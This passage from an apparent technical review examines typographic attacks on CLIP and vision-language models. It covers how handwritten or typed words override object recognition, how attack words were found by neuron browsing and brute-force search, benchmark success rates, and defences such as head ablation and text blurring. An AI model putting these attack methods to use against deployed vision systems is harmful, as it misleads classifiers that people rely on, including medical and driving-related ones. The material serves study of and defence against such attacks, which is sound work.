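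Lemesle and colleagues also challenge the multimodal-neuron explanation. People naming a picture with a word printed over it are slowed most when the word is close in meaning to the picture. Psychologists usually attribute this to words and pictures activating the same store of meanings. But words related to the picture changed CLIP's label no more often than unrelated ones. The researchers then compared the encoder's outputs for 156 pictures, first without text and then with the same word on all of them. Adding "animal" changed the similarities between pictures in much the same way as adding "person". They concluded that CLIP represents the written word "dog" differently from a picture of a dog. The results were similar for the six image encoders they tried, including RN50x4.

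This is good evidence that CLIP doesn't process words and pictures as people do, but weaker evidence against shared units. If a word adds a fixed amount to the activations, as the score formula suggests, then writing that word on every picture shifts all their activations in roughly the same way. The resemblances between the pictures may then survive whether or not some of the affected units also respond to real animals. The comparison also uses the encoder's whole output, where features common to all text can outweigh the differences between words. Goh and colleagues had this problem, so they subtracted the average over 10,000 written words before comparing any two.

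An attack doesn't need a fully shared representation of words and objects. In zero-shot classification, a written "dog" and a photographed dog could activate separate units and still both match the caption "a photo of a dog". This explanation is less likely for the linear probe, which is trained without the class names. If the word "trash" raises the probe's score for waste containers, some of the units it learned to use from photographs of bins must also respond to the word. Those units could still be specific to text, though, because some of the photographs may show bins with writing on them.

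### Colour words in the wrong ink

In the Stroop test, a psychology experiment, people see a colour word printed in a different colour, such as "red" in blue ink, and have to name the ink colour. The mismatch makes them slower and more likely to make mistakes. Goh and colleagues gave CLIP the same task. CLIP can't take longer over a harder image, but they report that it made errors at a very high rate, without giving a figure. Its neurons may explain why. One neuron that responds to the colour yellow also responds to the written words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon", so the word "yellow" in blue ink gives the model evidence for both colours.

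Teker, Xiao and colleagues later measured the effect in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models* (2026). They printed ten colour words in ten inks and asked CLIP separately about the word and the ink. On the 90 pictures where the two conflicted, CLIP identified the word 97.8% of the time and the ink about 20% of the time, when guessing would give 10%. When they scrambled the letters into nonsense but kept the font, size, position and ink the same, about 78% of the answers matched the ink. CLIP can evidently detect the colour of letters, but it usually fails to identify that colour when the letters spell the name of a different one.

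Teker and colleagues traced the imbalance to CLIP's image vectors, where differences between words are larger and easier to separate than differences between ink colours. Editing a vector along a direction linked to a word reliably changed the model's preference, while editing along directions linked to ink colour had much less effect. However, the colour test only partly stands in for tests with labelled objects. *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* (2025) reports that 35 of 47 vision-language models were clearly better at naming the written word than the object, while 37 of 43 did about equally well on words and colours.

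### Compared with an adversarial patch

Goh and colleagues say their best attacks reached a 97% success rate while changing about 7% of the pixels, which they consider competitive with the toaster sticker of Brown and colleagues. The comparison is loose because the two groups attacked different models. The bigger difference is that a typographic attack requires no optimisation or access to the model's weights. The attacker needs only a pen and a guess at a suitable word, and Goh and colleagues remark that even a six-year-old could do it.

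Written words also give the attacker more choice than the atlas patches, each of which is made for one pair of classes. The attacker can use the same procedure to target any class for which there is an effective word.

The main restriction on these attacks is that they work only on models that can read text. Optimised patches don't require this, and pixel-level attacks remain stronger when the attacker has access to the model. Fort took pictures whose labels a sticker had already changed and altered their pixels too slightly for people to notice, which easily moved the answer to a third class. When he confined the changes to the sticker, the same amount of alteration often failed. Anyone looking at the picture can also see a written label, although they may not find a word on a scrap of paper suspicious.

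## Did the neurons reveal the typographic attack, or explain one already suspected?

Goh and colleagues present the attack as an idea they got from the neurons. They describe units that react strongly to written words, then ask whether handwriting alone could fool the model. However, the list of contributions at the end of their article makes the order of events less clear. The order matters because the first of the four criteria requires internal evidence to have led to the input that makes the model fail, and anyone could notice, without looking at the units, that CLIP reads text.

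### Who noticed what

The list credits Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, with first observing that the model was learning to read and with proposing typographic attacks as a research direction "upon the discovery that CLIP was using text to classify images". Gabriel Goh, who led the project, discovered multimodal neurons, and he and Michael Petrov found the Spider-Man neuron by looking at top-activating images. Chelsea Voss confirmed that the attacks worked on both linear probes and zero-shot classification.

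So the model's developer proposed the attack, and he already knew that CLIP could read. The list doesn't show who discovered that CLIP was using text to classify images, or how. Someone may have worked it out from the units, since a word that activates the same unit as an object should also count towards that object's class. Or someone may have seen CLIP mislabel a picture with writing in it, then found the explanation in the units. The contributions are undated, so either is possible.

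There are some hints that the neurons revealed the attack. Radford advised Goh on the neuron project every week, and the project's credits include the discovery. But both men also co-wrote the original CLIP paper, so each probably knew much of what the other had found. Most likely, Radford first noticed that CLIP could read text in images, the neurons then suggested how strongly a written word might influence the model, and the attack followed. This sequence is a guess that a dated email could disprove.

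According to her entry, Voss studied how the units respond to pictures of dictionary words only after she had finished her work on the attacks. The systematic lists of words for each unit therefore probably came too late to inspire the first attacks, even though they look like the obvious place to find attack text.

### What the CLIP paper had already reported

CLIP was already known to be able to read. Radford and colleagues' abstract lists reading among the tasks on which they tested the model. They compared linear probes trained on CLIP's activations with probes trained on those of the best ImageNet model. Some of CLIP's largest gains were on the two tasks that require reading, which used film reviews shown as pictures and a collection of hateful and harmless internet memes. Guessing would get half the film reviews right, and most of the other networks they tested scored below 60%, far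 behind CLIP. Reading was therefore a new ability, which made it a sensible place to look for new weaknesses.

Radford and colleagues had also used reading in zero-shot classification, and found that putting quotation marks around the text or number in the caption improved the results. In such a test, CLIP has to choose a caption based on the text in the picture. Turning this into a typographic attack would only require adding an object that contradicts the words and seeing whether the object or the words decide the answer. When they discuss CLIP's limitations, they don't raise the possibility that words could override the object, and the problem they describe with handwriting is that CLIP reads it badly.

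### Players of a drawing game

Members of the public soon came across the same weakness. OpenAI released CLIP on 5 January 2021. By the end of the month, two start-ups, Roboflow and Booste, had launched Paint.wtf, a game in which people draw a silly prompt and CLIP ranks the drawings by how well they match it. Corrigan (2021) reviewed the game that month in *Compete to convince this AI you are the best artist*.

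Brad Dwyer, Roboflow's chief technology officer, wrote in the comments on Product Hunt's *paint.wtf* page that players had submitted more than 90,000 drawings since his team built the game that weekend, and that some had tried to cheat by writing out the prompt instead of drawing it. The team responded by penalising handwritten text. Hayden (2021), in *Notebook*, reported the penalty on 4 February, a month before OpenAI published its work on the neurons. This report supports Roboflow's later claim, in *How we built paint.wtf* (2021), written in mid-March, that it had a fix before the picture of the apple labelled "iPod" went viral.

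The fix used CLIP to compare each drawing with the caption "An image that contains handwriting" as well as with the prompt, and the game lowered the drawing's score if the handwriting caption was the better match. Written words can escape this penalty if they match the prompt very closely. On 9 February, a player commenting on MetaFilter's *Artist's Statement* (2021) compared two entries for "living in a van down by the river". A blue line shaped like a vehicle ranked around 2,400th, while a stick figure with the words "RIVER" and "VAN" ranked in the 40s. This suggests that writing still improved a drawing's rank after the penalty was introduced, but one pair of drawings is weak evidence, especially since the figure may have helped.

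The players had an easier task than an attacker does. They wanted CLIP to match a drawing to a prompt they already knew, and usually nothing else on the canvas conflicted with the words, whereas the label on the apple had to outweigh a clearly visible apple. Still, anyone who has seen a written word work in place of a drawing is close to the idea of writing the wrong word on an object. The players reached that point within days, without knowing anything about CLIP's units, because thousands of them were competing for a place on a leaderboard.

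None of this means that OpenAI took the idea from the game. The neuron article went through three anonymous reviews before it appeared on 4 March, so the team probably ran its experiments well before then, possibly before the game existed. Fort had also shown publicly that CLIP was easy to fool, but he did so by altering pixels. He tested written labels in response to OpenAI's announcement.

### Browsing neurons or trying every class name

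The order of events is clearer for the individual attack words, which Goh and colleagues found in two ways. They looked for units that seemed sensitive to particular text, which gave them the attacks on "piggy bank", "waste container" and "Siamese cat". They also searched all the ImageNet class names by brute force for short ones that worked as attacks when written on a picture, and found "rifle", "pizza", "radio", "iPod", "shark" and "library".

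The brute-force search required no knowledge of the neurons. It relied on the idea that writing a class's name in an image may make CLIP predict that class, which follows fairly directly from knowing that CLIP can read. The search produced six of the nine attacks, including the word on the famous apple.

Browsing found words that a search through class names would have missed, but they weren't reliably stronger attacks. One unit that responds to waste containers and necklaces also responds to the words "trash", "waste" and "garbage". Of the four attacks in the earlier table, "trash" did best, but "meow" and the dollar signs, also found by browsing, did worse than "shark", which came from the brute-force search.

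A larger search that looked only at the model's outputs could also have found "trash". Writing each of 10,000 common English words on 100 photographs would produce a million images to classify. Each classification gives a score for all 1,000 classes, so one pass would show which words push the model towards which classes. It would probably also find "meow", if the list included it. The dollar signs are the best candidate for a discovery that required inspecting the units, since few people would think to include a row of them in a list of words.

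The general attack therefore meets the first criterion only in part. CLIP's developer knew that the model could read before he proposed the attack, and it is unclear whether the units or the model's answers showed that text affected classification. For "trash", "meow" and the dollar signs, the internal evidence came first. The units also provided an explanation, which Paint.wtf players had no way of seeing, for why a related word can work as well as the class name.

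Whether the attack meets the second criterion, that nobody already knew of the flaw, depends on the date one uses. By March 2021 the public knew that written words could influence CLIP's output, but apparently not that they could override a visible object. If OpenAI's team had found the attack before the game launched, it was new when they found it.

### Biased associations in the same units

While browsing the units, the researchers also found associations that worried them more than the one with piggy banks. One unit responds to pictures of the words "Terrorism", "Attack", "Horror" and "Afraid", and also to "Islam", "Allah" and "Muslim". Because a single unit can mislead, Goh and colleagues checked whether the link appeared across the whole layer. They measured the cosine similarity between the activations for pictures of different words, after subtracting the average over many words as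 in their other comparisons. Without the subtraction, "Terrorism" and "Muslim" have a similarity of about 0.98, which means very little because both pictures show black text on a white background. After the subtraction, "Terrorist" and "Muslims" have a similarity of 0.52, the highest the researchers saw between "Terrorist" and any word that doesn't contain "terror".

This is good evidence that the association is not a quirk of one unit. But it comes from activations for written words, so it doesn't establish how CLIP would label a photograph of a Muslim. The researchers warn that a unit for a sensitive topic doesn't necessarily make a model prejudiced. For example, a unit that responds to hateful content might help CLIP match a hateful picture with a caption that rebuts it.

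Besides the unit linking immigration with Latin America, OpenAI reported one that responds to both dark-skinned people and gorillas. It noted that other companies' photo-tagging systems had already made the offensive mistake of confusing the two. This type of failure was therefore already known, and the unit was a sign that CLIP might share it.

### The test on faces

Radford and colleagues had tested for that failure without examining any units. They had CLIP classify 10,000 photographs from FairFace, a set of faces balanced by race, gender and age. The possible answers were 14 combinations of race and gender, plus "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". CLIP put 4.9% of the faces in one of the four non-human classes, and the rate varied widely across FairFace categories.

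| FairFace category | Non-human classes | Crime-related classes |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 14.4% | 16.4% |
| Indian | 7.6% | 24.4% |
| White | 5.5% | 24.9% |
| Latino | 3.7% | 10.8% |
| Middle Eastern | 2.0% | 19.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 1.9% | 4.4% |
| East Asian | 0.0% | 1.3% |

The non-human column agrees with what the gorilla unit would suggest, but the crime column is harder to predict from the units. CLIP put White and Indian faces in the crime-related classes at the highest rates, whereas the link between the Middle East and terrorism alone might have suggested Middle Eastern faces. The comparison is imperfect because "terrorist" was not among the possible answers. CLIP also put 16.5% of men's faces in the crime-related classes, compared with 9.8% of women's.

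The researchers then noticed that CLIP was especially likely to put young people in the offensive classes, so they added "child" to the possible answers. For children aged three to nine, the share put in either a non-human or a crime-related class fell from 35.0% to 4.3%. Nobody could have learned this from the image encoder's units alone, because they respond to a face in the same way whatever the possible answers are. The size of the failure depended on which answers the person using the model chose to include.

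For bias, researchers measured the failure by testing the model's answers. The units are a possible explanation, but these experiments have not confirmed it. The gorilla unit is in RN50x4, whereas the CLIP paper's results come from a vision transformer unless otherwise noted. A direct test would run the face photographs through RN50x4 with that unit on and then off, and compare how many faces are assigned to the non-human classes.

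The face test also had a weakness, because somebody had to think of putting "gorilla" on the list. OpenAI argues that interpretability could reveal harmful associations before anyone thinks to test for them. Goh and colleagues found several candidates when they worked out which image units CLIP uses for sentences about emotions. A unit for Asian culture contributes to "pressured", and one for overweight people contributes to "confident". They also suggest that CLIP might treat parents differently when a child's drawing is visible in the background, a bias that few testers would look for. They had tested the written words with photographs, but they didn't do the same for these leads.

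Broad tests of a model's answers can also produce surprises. Radford and colleagues gave CLIP photographs of members of the US Congress and a list of 300 occupations. When they counted every label that CLIP gave a probability of at least 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" began to appear for the women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for the men.

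## Do attacks with written words still work, and has knowing the mechanism helped to stop them?

Handwritten labels still fool most CLIP models, including ones trained well after the apple labeled "iPod" became a famous example. They also fool many vision-language models, which connect an image encoder to a language model so that people can ask questions about a picture. Since 2025, several groups have traced how CLIP processes writing internally and used what they found to weaken the attack. Their defenses work well on CLIP but do little for vision-language models, and in the one direct comparison, blurring the text in the picture worked better.

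### Sticky notes in real photographs

Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, assembled the largest collection of real typographic attacks so far. Nine people used their phones to photograph everyday objects, each next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, such as a clock beside a note reading "taxi". The 1,162 photographs cover 660 objects and 206 words. The researchers made a clean copy of every photograph by painting over the writing in the note's colour. The note remains in the clean copy, so any drop in accuracy from the clean copy to the original must come from the word.

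Each model had to choose between two answers, the object and the written word. Guessing would therefore give 50%.

| Model | Writing painted over | Writing visible |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP RN50 (OpenAI) | 97.8% | 36.6% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14-336 (OpenAI) | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 (trained on LAION-2B) | 98.7% | 69.2% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 99.2% | 81.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6 13B | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA 1.6 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |
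| Gemma 3 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

The first four are CLIP-type models and the rest are vision-language models. OpenAI's original CLIP models pick the written word about two times in three, which is worse than guessing. Across 99 CLIP-type models, the writing lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average. The test makes the attack somewhat easier, because the written word is always one of the two possible answers.

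Westerhoff and colleagues also digitally typed the same words onto the clean photographs. For CLIP-type models, the typed words lowered accuracy by 36 points, ten more than the handwriting did. The researchers concluded that synthetic attacks are a reliable substitute for real ones, but this gap means that results on synthetic pictures probably overstate how well handwritten attacks would work.

Some of the words, such as "pedestrian" and "no left turn", matter for driving. Westerhoff and colleagues cite earlier work on typographic attacks against driving systems, but their own test used still photographs and a choice of two labels, which is weak evidence of what a vehicle would do at a junction.

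### Which models resist

Westerhoff and colleagues found no noticeable relation between a CLIP model's number of parameters and how much accuracy it lost under attack. Models that cut the picture into smaller patches generally did worse. SigLIP, a relative of CLIP with a different training objective, did better than CLIP when both were trained on the same data.

The training data made a large difference. Ten models with the same ViT-B/16 design, each trained on a different collection, scored between 68.4% and 91.8% on the attacked photographs. A model trained on the unfiltered CommonPool collection scored 88.7%, while one trained only on the CommonPool pairs of images and captions that OpenAI's CLIP rated as good matches scored 71.2%. A likely explanation is that CLIP gives high ratings to pictures with the caption's words written in them, so the filter fills the training set with examples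 that a model can match by reading alone. The more resistant models may simply be worse at reading, which this test doesn't measure.

A vision-language model's accuracy in the test depended heavily on its language model. All the LLaVA models tested use OpenAI's ViT-L/14-336 as their image encoder, which scored 33.9% by itself. Accuracy rose to 58.0% with a 13-billion-parameter language model attached and to 84.9% with a 34-billion-parameter one. The encoder's output must therefore still contain much information about the object, even when CLIP's own method picks the wrong caption. Larger models were not always more accurate, as the 90-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Vision scored only 71.0%.

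Newer open models remain vulnerable on harder questions. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested several in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* using RIO-Bench, which asks multiple-choice questions about pictures with misleading text at three levels of difficulty. Qwen3-VL 8B answered 94.9% correctly without the text, 74.1% with the easiest attacks and 64.5% with the hardest. With the hardest attacks, InternVL3.5 8B fell from 95.3% to 50.3% and Gemma 3 12B from 94.6% to 46.1%. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, the two most resistant models in the table above, date from 2024 and 2025, and neither group tested their successors.

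### How a written word reaches CLIP's output

Most CLIP models now use a vision transformer instead of the convolutional network that Goh and colleagues studied. A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches and represents each one by a list of numbers called a token. An extra token, the class token, gathers information from the patch tokens layer by layer, and its final value becomes the encoding that CLIP compares with captions.

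Attention heads move information between tokens. To update the class token, a head gives all tokens, including the class token itself, weights that add up to 1, then adds the weighted mixture of their contents. A written word can therefore change CLIP's answer only if some heads carry information about it from the patches into the class token.

*Dyslexify*, first released in August 2025, describes a search for those heads. The researchers typed a wrong class name onto pictures from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. At every layer they trained two linear probes on the class token, one to identify the object and one to identify the written class. The written-class probe had low accuracy in the early layers, but its accuracy rose sharply in the second half of the network and exceeded 99% by the last layer in every model they tried. The object probe improved gradually. This difference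 suggested that a small number of heads add information about the written word to the class token.

To find them, the researchers took 10,000 photographs that contained little text and added words along the bottom edge. They then gave head $i$ in layer $\ell$ the score

$$T_{i,\ell} = \sum_{x} \frac{\sum_{t \in \text{text}} A_{i,\ell,t}(x)}{\sum_{t} A_{i,\ell,t}(x)}$$

where $A_{i,\ell,t}(x)$ is the weight that the class token gives to patch $t$ of picture $x$. The upper sum covers only the patches with writing, and the lower one covers all the patches. If a head puts 0.3 of its weight on the writing, 0.2 on the rest of the picture and 0.5 on the class token, that picture adds 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6 to the score. In the smallest model, a few heads scored more than two standard deviations above the average, all of them in the second half of the network.

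A high score shows where a head's weight goes, but not whether the head does harm, so the researchers went down the ranking and switched off one head at a time by setting its contribution to the class token to zero. They kept a head off only if this improved accuracy on the pictures with misleading words. They stopped once accuracy on clean pictures fell by one percentage point, or after ten heads in a row brought no improvement. The procedure switched off 8 of 144 heads in the smallest model, and no more than about 10% in any model.

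The researchers also gradually shifted weight from the patches to the class token in the selected heads, and the attacks became steadily less effective. A head that puts all its weight on the class token brings in nothing from the patches. In one picture of a firearm with the word "banana" on it, CLIP's probability for "firearm" rose from 3.2% to 75.4%. No comparable evidence exists for the finance neuron.

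The highest-scoring head in the smallest model also responded to some ordinary ImageNet photographs. The researchers found incidental text in these photographs, such as watermarks and copyright tags, the same kind of mark that had revealed which PASCAL VOC images showed horses.

### What switching off the heads achieves

Accuracy on the ImageNet-100 pictures with a wrong class name rose from 46.9% to 66.8% in the smallest model and from 61.9% to 78.6% in the largest. It rose by 9 to 31 points on three other benchmarks, mostly photos of objects with sticky notes. Accuracy on clean ImageNet-100 pictures changed by less than a point in every model. The largest loss on any clean dataset was 1.7 points, when one model classified types of aircraft.

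The researchers then tested WhyLesionCLIP, a medical model that classifies photographs of skin lesions. Digitally adding misleading labels to the photographs lowered its accuracy on a melanoma dataset from 84.1% to 62.1%, and switching off the selected heads brought it back to 81.4%. On HAM10k, a dataset with seven diagnoses, the labels lowered accuracy from 35.7% to 19.5%, and switching off the heads raised it only to 24.4%.

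Nobody has tested *Dyslexify* against an attacker who knows about it. The researchers say such a test isn't feasible because an attacker can't use gradients to optimise written words against the defence. But an attacker could do without gradients and try words, fonts and positions one after another against a repaired model.

### Finding the heads without labelled pictures

*Dyslexify* needs labelled pictures and has to re-test the model for every head it considers. On a powerful graphics processor, this took about an hour for the smallest model and almost seven hours for a larger one. A head can also give heavy weight to a patch with writing while passing on something other than the word.

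*Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the computer-vision conference ECCV, deals with both problems by looking at what each head passes on. The researchers pick a random direction in the space of the head's possible outputs. They then calculate how far the head's output would move in that direction if the class token gave slightly more weight to patch $j$. Let $A_j$ be the weight of the patch, $V_j$ the amount its contents point in the chosen direction, and $F$ the weighted average of those amounts over all the tokens. Increasing the patch's raw attention score $s_j$, from which the head computes the weight, changes $F$ at the rate

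$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial s_j} = A_j\,(V_j - F)$$

The result is positive when the patch pushes the output further in that direction than the average token does. The researchers average the positive values separately over the patches with writing and over the other patches. A head's score is the first average divided by the sum of the two, so averages of 0.03 and 0.01 give a score of 0.75. They repeat this for many random directions and pictures, and select heads whose average score is well above that of the other heads in their layer. The method needs only 1,280 unlabelled pictures, to which the researchers add text themselves, and takes less than a minute.

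They justify the random directions with a lottery argument. If a single direction has probability $p$ of lining up well with a feature for text, then the number of directions needed to find at least one with probability $P$ is

$$K \ge \frac{\log(1-P)}{\log(1-p)}$$

If $p$ is 1%, for example, 299 directions would give a 95% chance. But the score averages over all the directions instead of using the best one, so this argument doesn't fully explain why the method works. A simpler explanation is that in a head that mainly carries text, the patches with writing dominate the output in almost any direction.

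The group's later paper supports the simpler explanation. Liu and colleagues trained a dictionary of components for each head, hoping that each component would stand for one concept. They checked several ways of ranking heads against the effect of switching each head off. A text score calculated directly, without a dictionary, ranked the heads slightly better than the same kind of score computed from the dictionaries.

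The dictionaries were more useful for a second measure, the Clarity Score, which is how similar the pictures that most activate a component are to each other, according to CLIP. A component for mallards scores high because its pictures look alike, while a component for text scores low because product labels, book covers and watermarks have little in common except the writing. Heads whose components have unusually low scores are therefore likely to carry text. This measure requires neither labels nor pictures with added text, so it comes closest to finding these heads without already knowing about the attack. Someone would still have to work out why a head that responds to such varied pictures matters.

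Written words can also distort the Clarity Score. When the researchers added one of five words to each picture used for scoring, CLIP rated pictures with the same word as similar, and the heads for text no longer stood out. In the smallest model, the correlation between the ranking and the heads' measured effects fell from 0.61 to 0.17. Comparing the pictures with DINOv2, an image model trained without text, avoided the problem.

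### How large the gains are

After selecting the heads, Liu and colleagues moved all of the heads' weight to the class token. The largest improvement was 46.9 points, for one of the five CLIP models on one of the four benchmarks. That benchmark is a small set of photographs with sticky notes, and the model's accuracy on it rose from 39.4% to 86.2%. Averaged over the five models, the gains from the Clarity Score were between 15 and 37 points. On clean pictures, the largest model lost 3.3 points, although the paper's summary reports a loss of at most 1%, which is correct for the average.

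They reduced this loss by switching off a head only when its contribution to the class token was unusually large compared with that for pictures without text. The largest model then lost 0.4 points, but the protection was weaker on average.

To check whether switching off any group of heads would help, the paper also tested 20 random selections of the same size for each model. On average, these changed accuracy under attack by −5.1 to +7.9 points, depending on the model, and lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 3.9 to 11.6 points. Switching off the heads chosen by the Clarity Score raised accuracy under attack by 12.8 to 23.3 points. For the largest model, the best random selection came within 0.2 points of the chosen heads, but the overall results clearly show that it matters which heads are switched off.

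Two other projects changed different parts of the network. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few components from a large learned dictionary. The researchers compared pictures with and without added words and picked the components that were much more active when words were present, along with others pointing in similar directions. They removed these 495 components, about 1% of the dictionary, from CLIP's last layer. Accuracy on the same small sticky-note set rose from 54% to 79%, but it rose by only 4 and 6 points on two other benchmarks and fell by 0.7 points on ImageNet.

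*Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) reports the lowest attack success rates. Attacks on unmodified vision transformers succeeded 39.1% of the time when the added text was large and 39.4% when it was small. Adjusting the pathways that carry text cut these rates to 2.8% and 1.6%. Accuracy on clean pictures hardly changed. Adjustments in early layers also worked, even though the probes in *Dyslexify* could identify the written class only in later layers. Early layers may detect writing before the class token holds any information about which word it is. Even when an attack fails, the model can still answer incorrectly by choosing a third label.

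### Defences that need no look inside

Engineers can also defend CLIP against misleading words through training, without examining its internal features. One earlier method, PAINT, fine-tunes the model on pictures with typed attacks and then averages the new weights with the old ones. Another method learns a transformation of CLIP's output. Defense-Prefix leaves the model unchanged and uses attacked pictures to learn a token that is placed before the class name in each caption.

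The table gives average accuracy over five CLIP models. RTA-100 has 1,000 attacked pictures. The PAINT project's benchmark has 110, so differences of a point or two on it mean little.

| Defence | Clean ImageNet-100 | RTA-100 | PAINT benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 55.1% |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 67.8% |
| *Dyslexify* | 81.0% | 68.5% | 72.2% |
| Random directions | 81.0% | 71.7% | 74.7% |
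| Clarity Score | 80.5% | 69.9% | 70.9% |
| Clarity Score, off only when needed | 81.4% | 67.7% | 68.4% |

The methods that select heads beat the learned prefix on both benchmarks, though they mostly lose slightly more accuracy on clean pictures. Their advantage is less consistent for individual models. On the small sticky-note set, Defense-Prefix raised one mid-sized model's accuracy from 50.6% to 82.8%, while *Dyslexify* raised it to only 60.6%. The approaches can also be combined, because the prefix changes the captions and the other methods change the image encoder. Using both the prefix and the sparse autoencoder gave 88% accuracy on that set, compared with 83% for the prefix alone.

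A much simpler defence is to remove the writing before CLIP receives the picture. At a reviewer's suggestion, *Dyslexify* tested this by running a standard text detector on each picture and blurring whatever it found. On ImageNet-100 pictures with typed words, blurring beat switching off heads in all five models, by 1.7 to 10.8 points. It changed accuracy on clean pictures by at most 0.3 points. Combining the two defences was generally no better than blurring alone.

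The researchers reply that the detector has to run on every picture, whereas their model needs no extra computation after a one-time change, and that blurring text reveals nothing about the model. The first point is a practical advantage, but the second doesn't make the model safer. A stronger argument would be that a detector might miss scrawled or distorted handwriting that CLIP can still read. The comparison used ordinary printed fonts, so it didn't test this.

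These results make the practical case for studying the mechanism weaker than the gains suggest. Every defence also began with a well-known flaw, and knowing the attack helped researchers find the mechanism more than the reverse. None of the defences uses the multimodal neurons that Goh and colleagues described, and nearly all find the relevant heads or components by adding words to pictures and looking for what changes.

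### Why the repairs barely help vision-language models

*Dyslexify* stops writing from reaching the class token but leaves the patch tokens alone. Many vision-language models pass all the patch tokens to the language model, instead of only the class token, so the language model could still read the word from them. The researchers acknowledge this limitation.

Liu and colleagues therefore switched off the selected heads for every token when they applied the random-direction method to seven vision-language models. Average accuracy on the attacked RIO-Bench questions rose by between 0.01 and 1.73 points. Gemma 3 4B improved the most, from 44.4% to 46.1%, but still got more than half the questions wrong. The InternVL models' accuracy hardly changed.

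Their later method gave similarly small gains. In a control test on Gemma 3 12B, switching off an equal number of random heads worked just as well against the easy and medium attacks. The chosen heads did better only on the hardest attacks, with 28 more correct answers out of 3,166. The researchers therefore don't claim that their choice of heads is better than chance for these models.

One possible reason is that information about written words reaches the language model by many paths, and blocking a few late in the encoder leaves the others open. Another is that the main problem is now in the language model, which receives both the object and the word and has to select the one the question is about. No change to the encoder can make that selection. The large improvement from LLaVA 13B to 34B, which use the same encoder, fits the second explanation.

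### What a model loses when it reads less

The defences damage CLIP's useful ability to read. *Dyslexify* measured the damage on IIIT5K, a benchmark in which the model picks from a list the word shown in a picture. With a short list, the smallest model's accuracy fell from 55.5% to 25.0%, and the largest model's from 74.8% to 54.5%. The researchers say the repaired models are unsuitable for tasks that benefit from reading, and recommend them where the danger from misleading text outweighs the value of being able to read.

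That would suit a classifier for skin lesions, which rarely needs to read text. It would be a poor choice for moderating hateful memes, because the offensive part is often the caption, and Radford and colleagues had found that this was one of the tasks where CLIP's ability to read helped most. A model that ignored the words on a road sign or a medicine bottle could be dangerous even without an attack.

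Switching heads off only when needed doesn't solve this. Liu and colleagues' method switches off a head when its contribution is unusually large, which tends to happen when a picture contains writing, whether misleading or helpful. This protects accuracy on pictures without text, which researchers usually use to measure the harm a defence does. Liu and colleagues leave the effect on reading for future work. They also found that, in the smallest model, scrambled letters identify almost the same heads as real words, so the heads seem to respond to the look of writing regardless of whether it is true.

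A model may not need to give up reading to resist these attacks. Westerhoff and colleagues found that using larger language models in large vision-language models improved both accuracy on the sticky-note photographs and performance on reading tests. These models also receive a question, such as "What entity is depicted in the image?", which makes it fairly clear that the answer is the clock, whereas CLIP receives only a list of captions.

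## Which misleading cues in ImageNet classifiers were found by labelling units?

The baseball patch and the words that fool CLIP were found by browsing a network's features and following up whatever looked odd. Two groups instead worked through ImageNet class by class, asking people to judge whether the features that raise a class's score belong to the object. A group at the University of Maryland did this first, using single units. A group at the University of Tübingen then used combinations of units and tested the results on ordinary photographs that don't contain the object.

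### Units that people can read

In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) wanted to find spurious features without guessing them first. Testers usually start from a list of suspected cues, such as grass for cows, and collect or label pictures to check each one. This takes a lot of work for 1,000 classes and misses any cue that nobody thinks of.

Singla and Feizi used the 2,048 units in the last layer of a ResNet-50 as ready-made detectors of visual cues. Their network had gone through adversarial training, meaning it learned from pictures altered to make it misclassify them. In an ordinary network, altering a picture to excite a unit often produces noise or changes too slight to see. Such changes have largely no effect on an adversarially trained network, so the picture has to change visibly, usually into something people can recognise. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy. Singla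 and Feizi's network classifies 57.9% of ImageNet's test images correctly, while an ordinary ResNet-50 can reach 81.2%. Few people would use such a network in practice, so a cue found in it matters only if ordinary networks rely on it too.

With 2,048 units and 1,000 classes, there are about two million pairs to look at. To choose among them, the researchers gave unit $j$ an importance for class $i$ of

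$$IV_{i,j} = \bar{r}_j(i)\, w_{i,j}$$

where $\bar{r}_j(i)$ is the unit's average activation over the training images that the network assigns to the class, and $w_{i,j}$ is the weight that connects the unit to the class score. A unit with an average activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 has an importance of 1, so it ranks below one with an activation of 0.5 and a weight of 3. They kept the top five units for each class. An earlier method that Singla had worked on ranked units by how well they predicted the network's mistakes, but this overlooks any cue that gives the network the right answer for the wrong reason.

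Five workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk then judged each pair of a class and a unit. They saw the five images in the class that activated the unit most, heatmaps of where it was active, and copies of the images altered to activate it further. They also saw the name and definition of the class and three example photographs. Each worker decided whether the highlighted area was part of the main object, a separate object or the background, and the majority answer counted.

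The study covered 232 classes with five units each, or 1,160 pairs. The workers judged 160 pairs spurious, and 93 classes had at least one. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five units were spurious. The researchers had chosen classes with unusually high or low accuracy, but the proportion changed little when *Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) extended the labelling to all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Of those 5,000 pairs, 630 were spurious, spread over 357 classes.

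### Adding noise to the water around a duck

To check whether an ordinary classifier depends on these cues, Singla and Feizi took the 65 training images of a class that most activated each unit. They turned the unit's heatmap into a mask $m$, with values from 0 to 1, and changed each image $x$ to

$$x + \sigma\,(z \odot m)$$

where $z$ is random noise and $\sigma$ sets its strength. The noise is strongest where the unit is most active. At the strength they used, people can still easily see what is in the picture.

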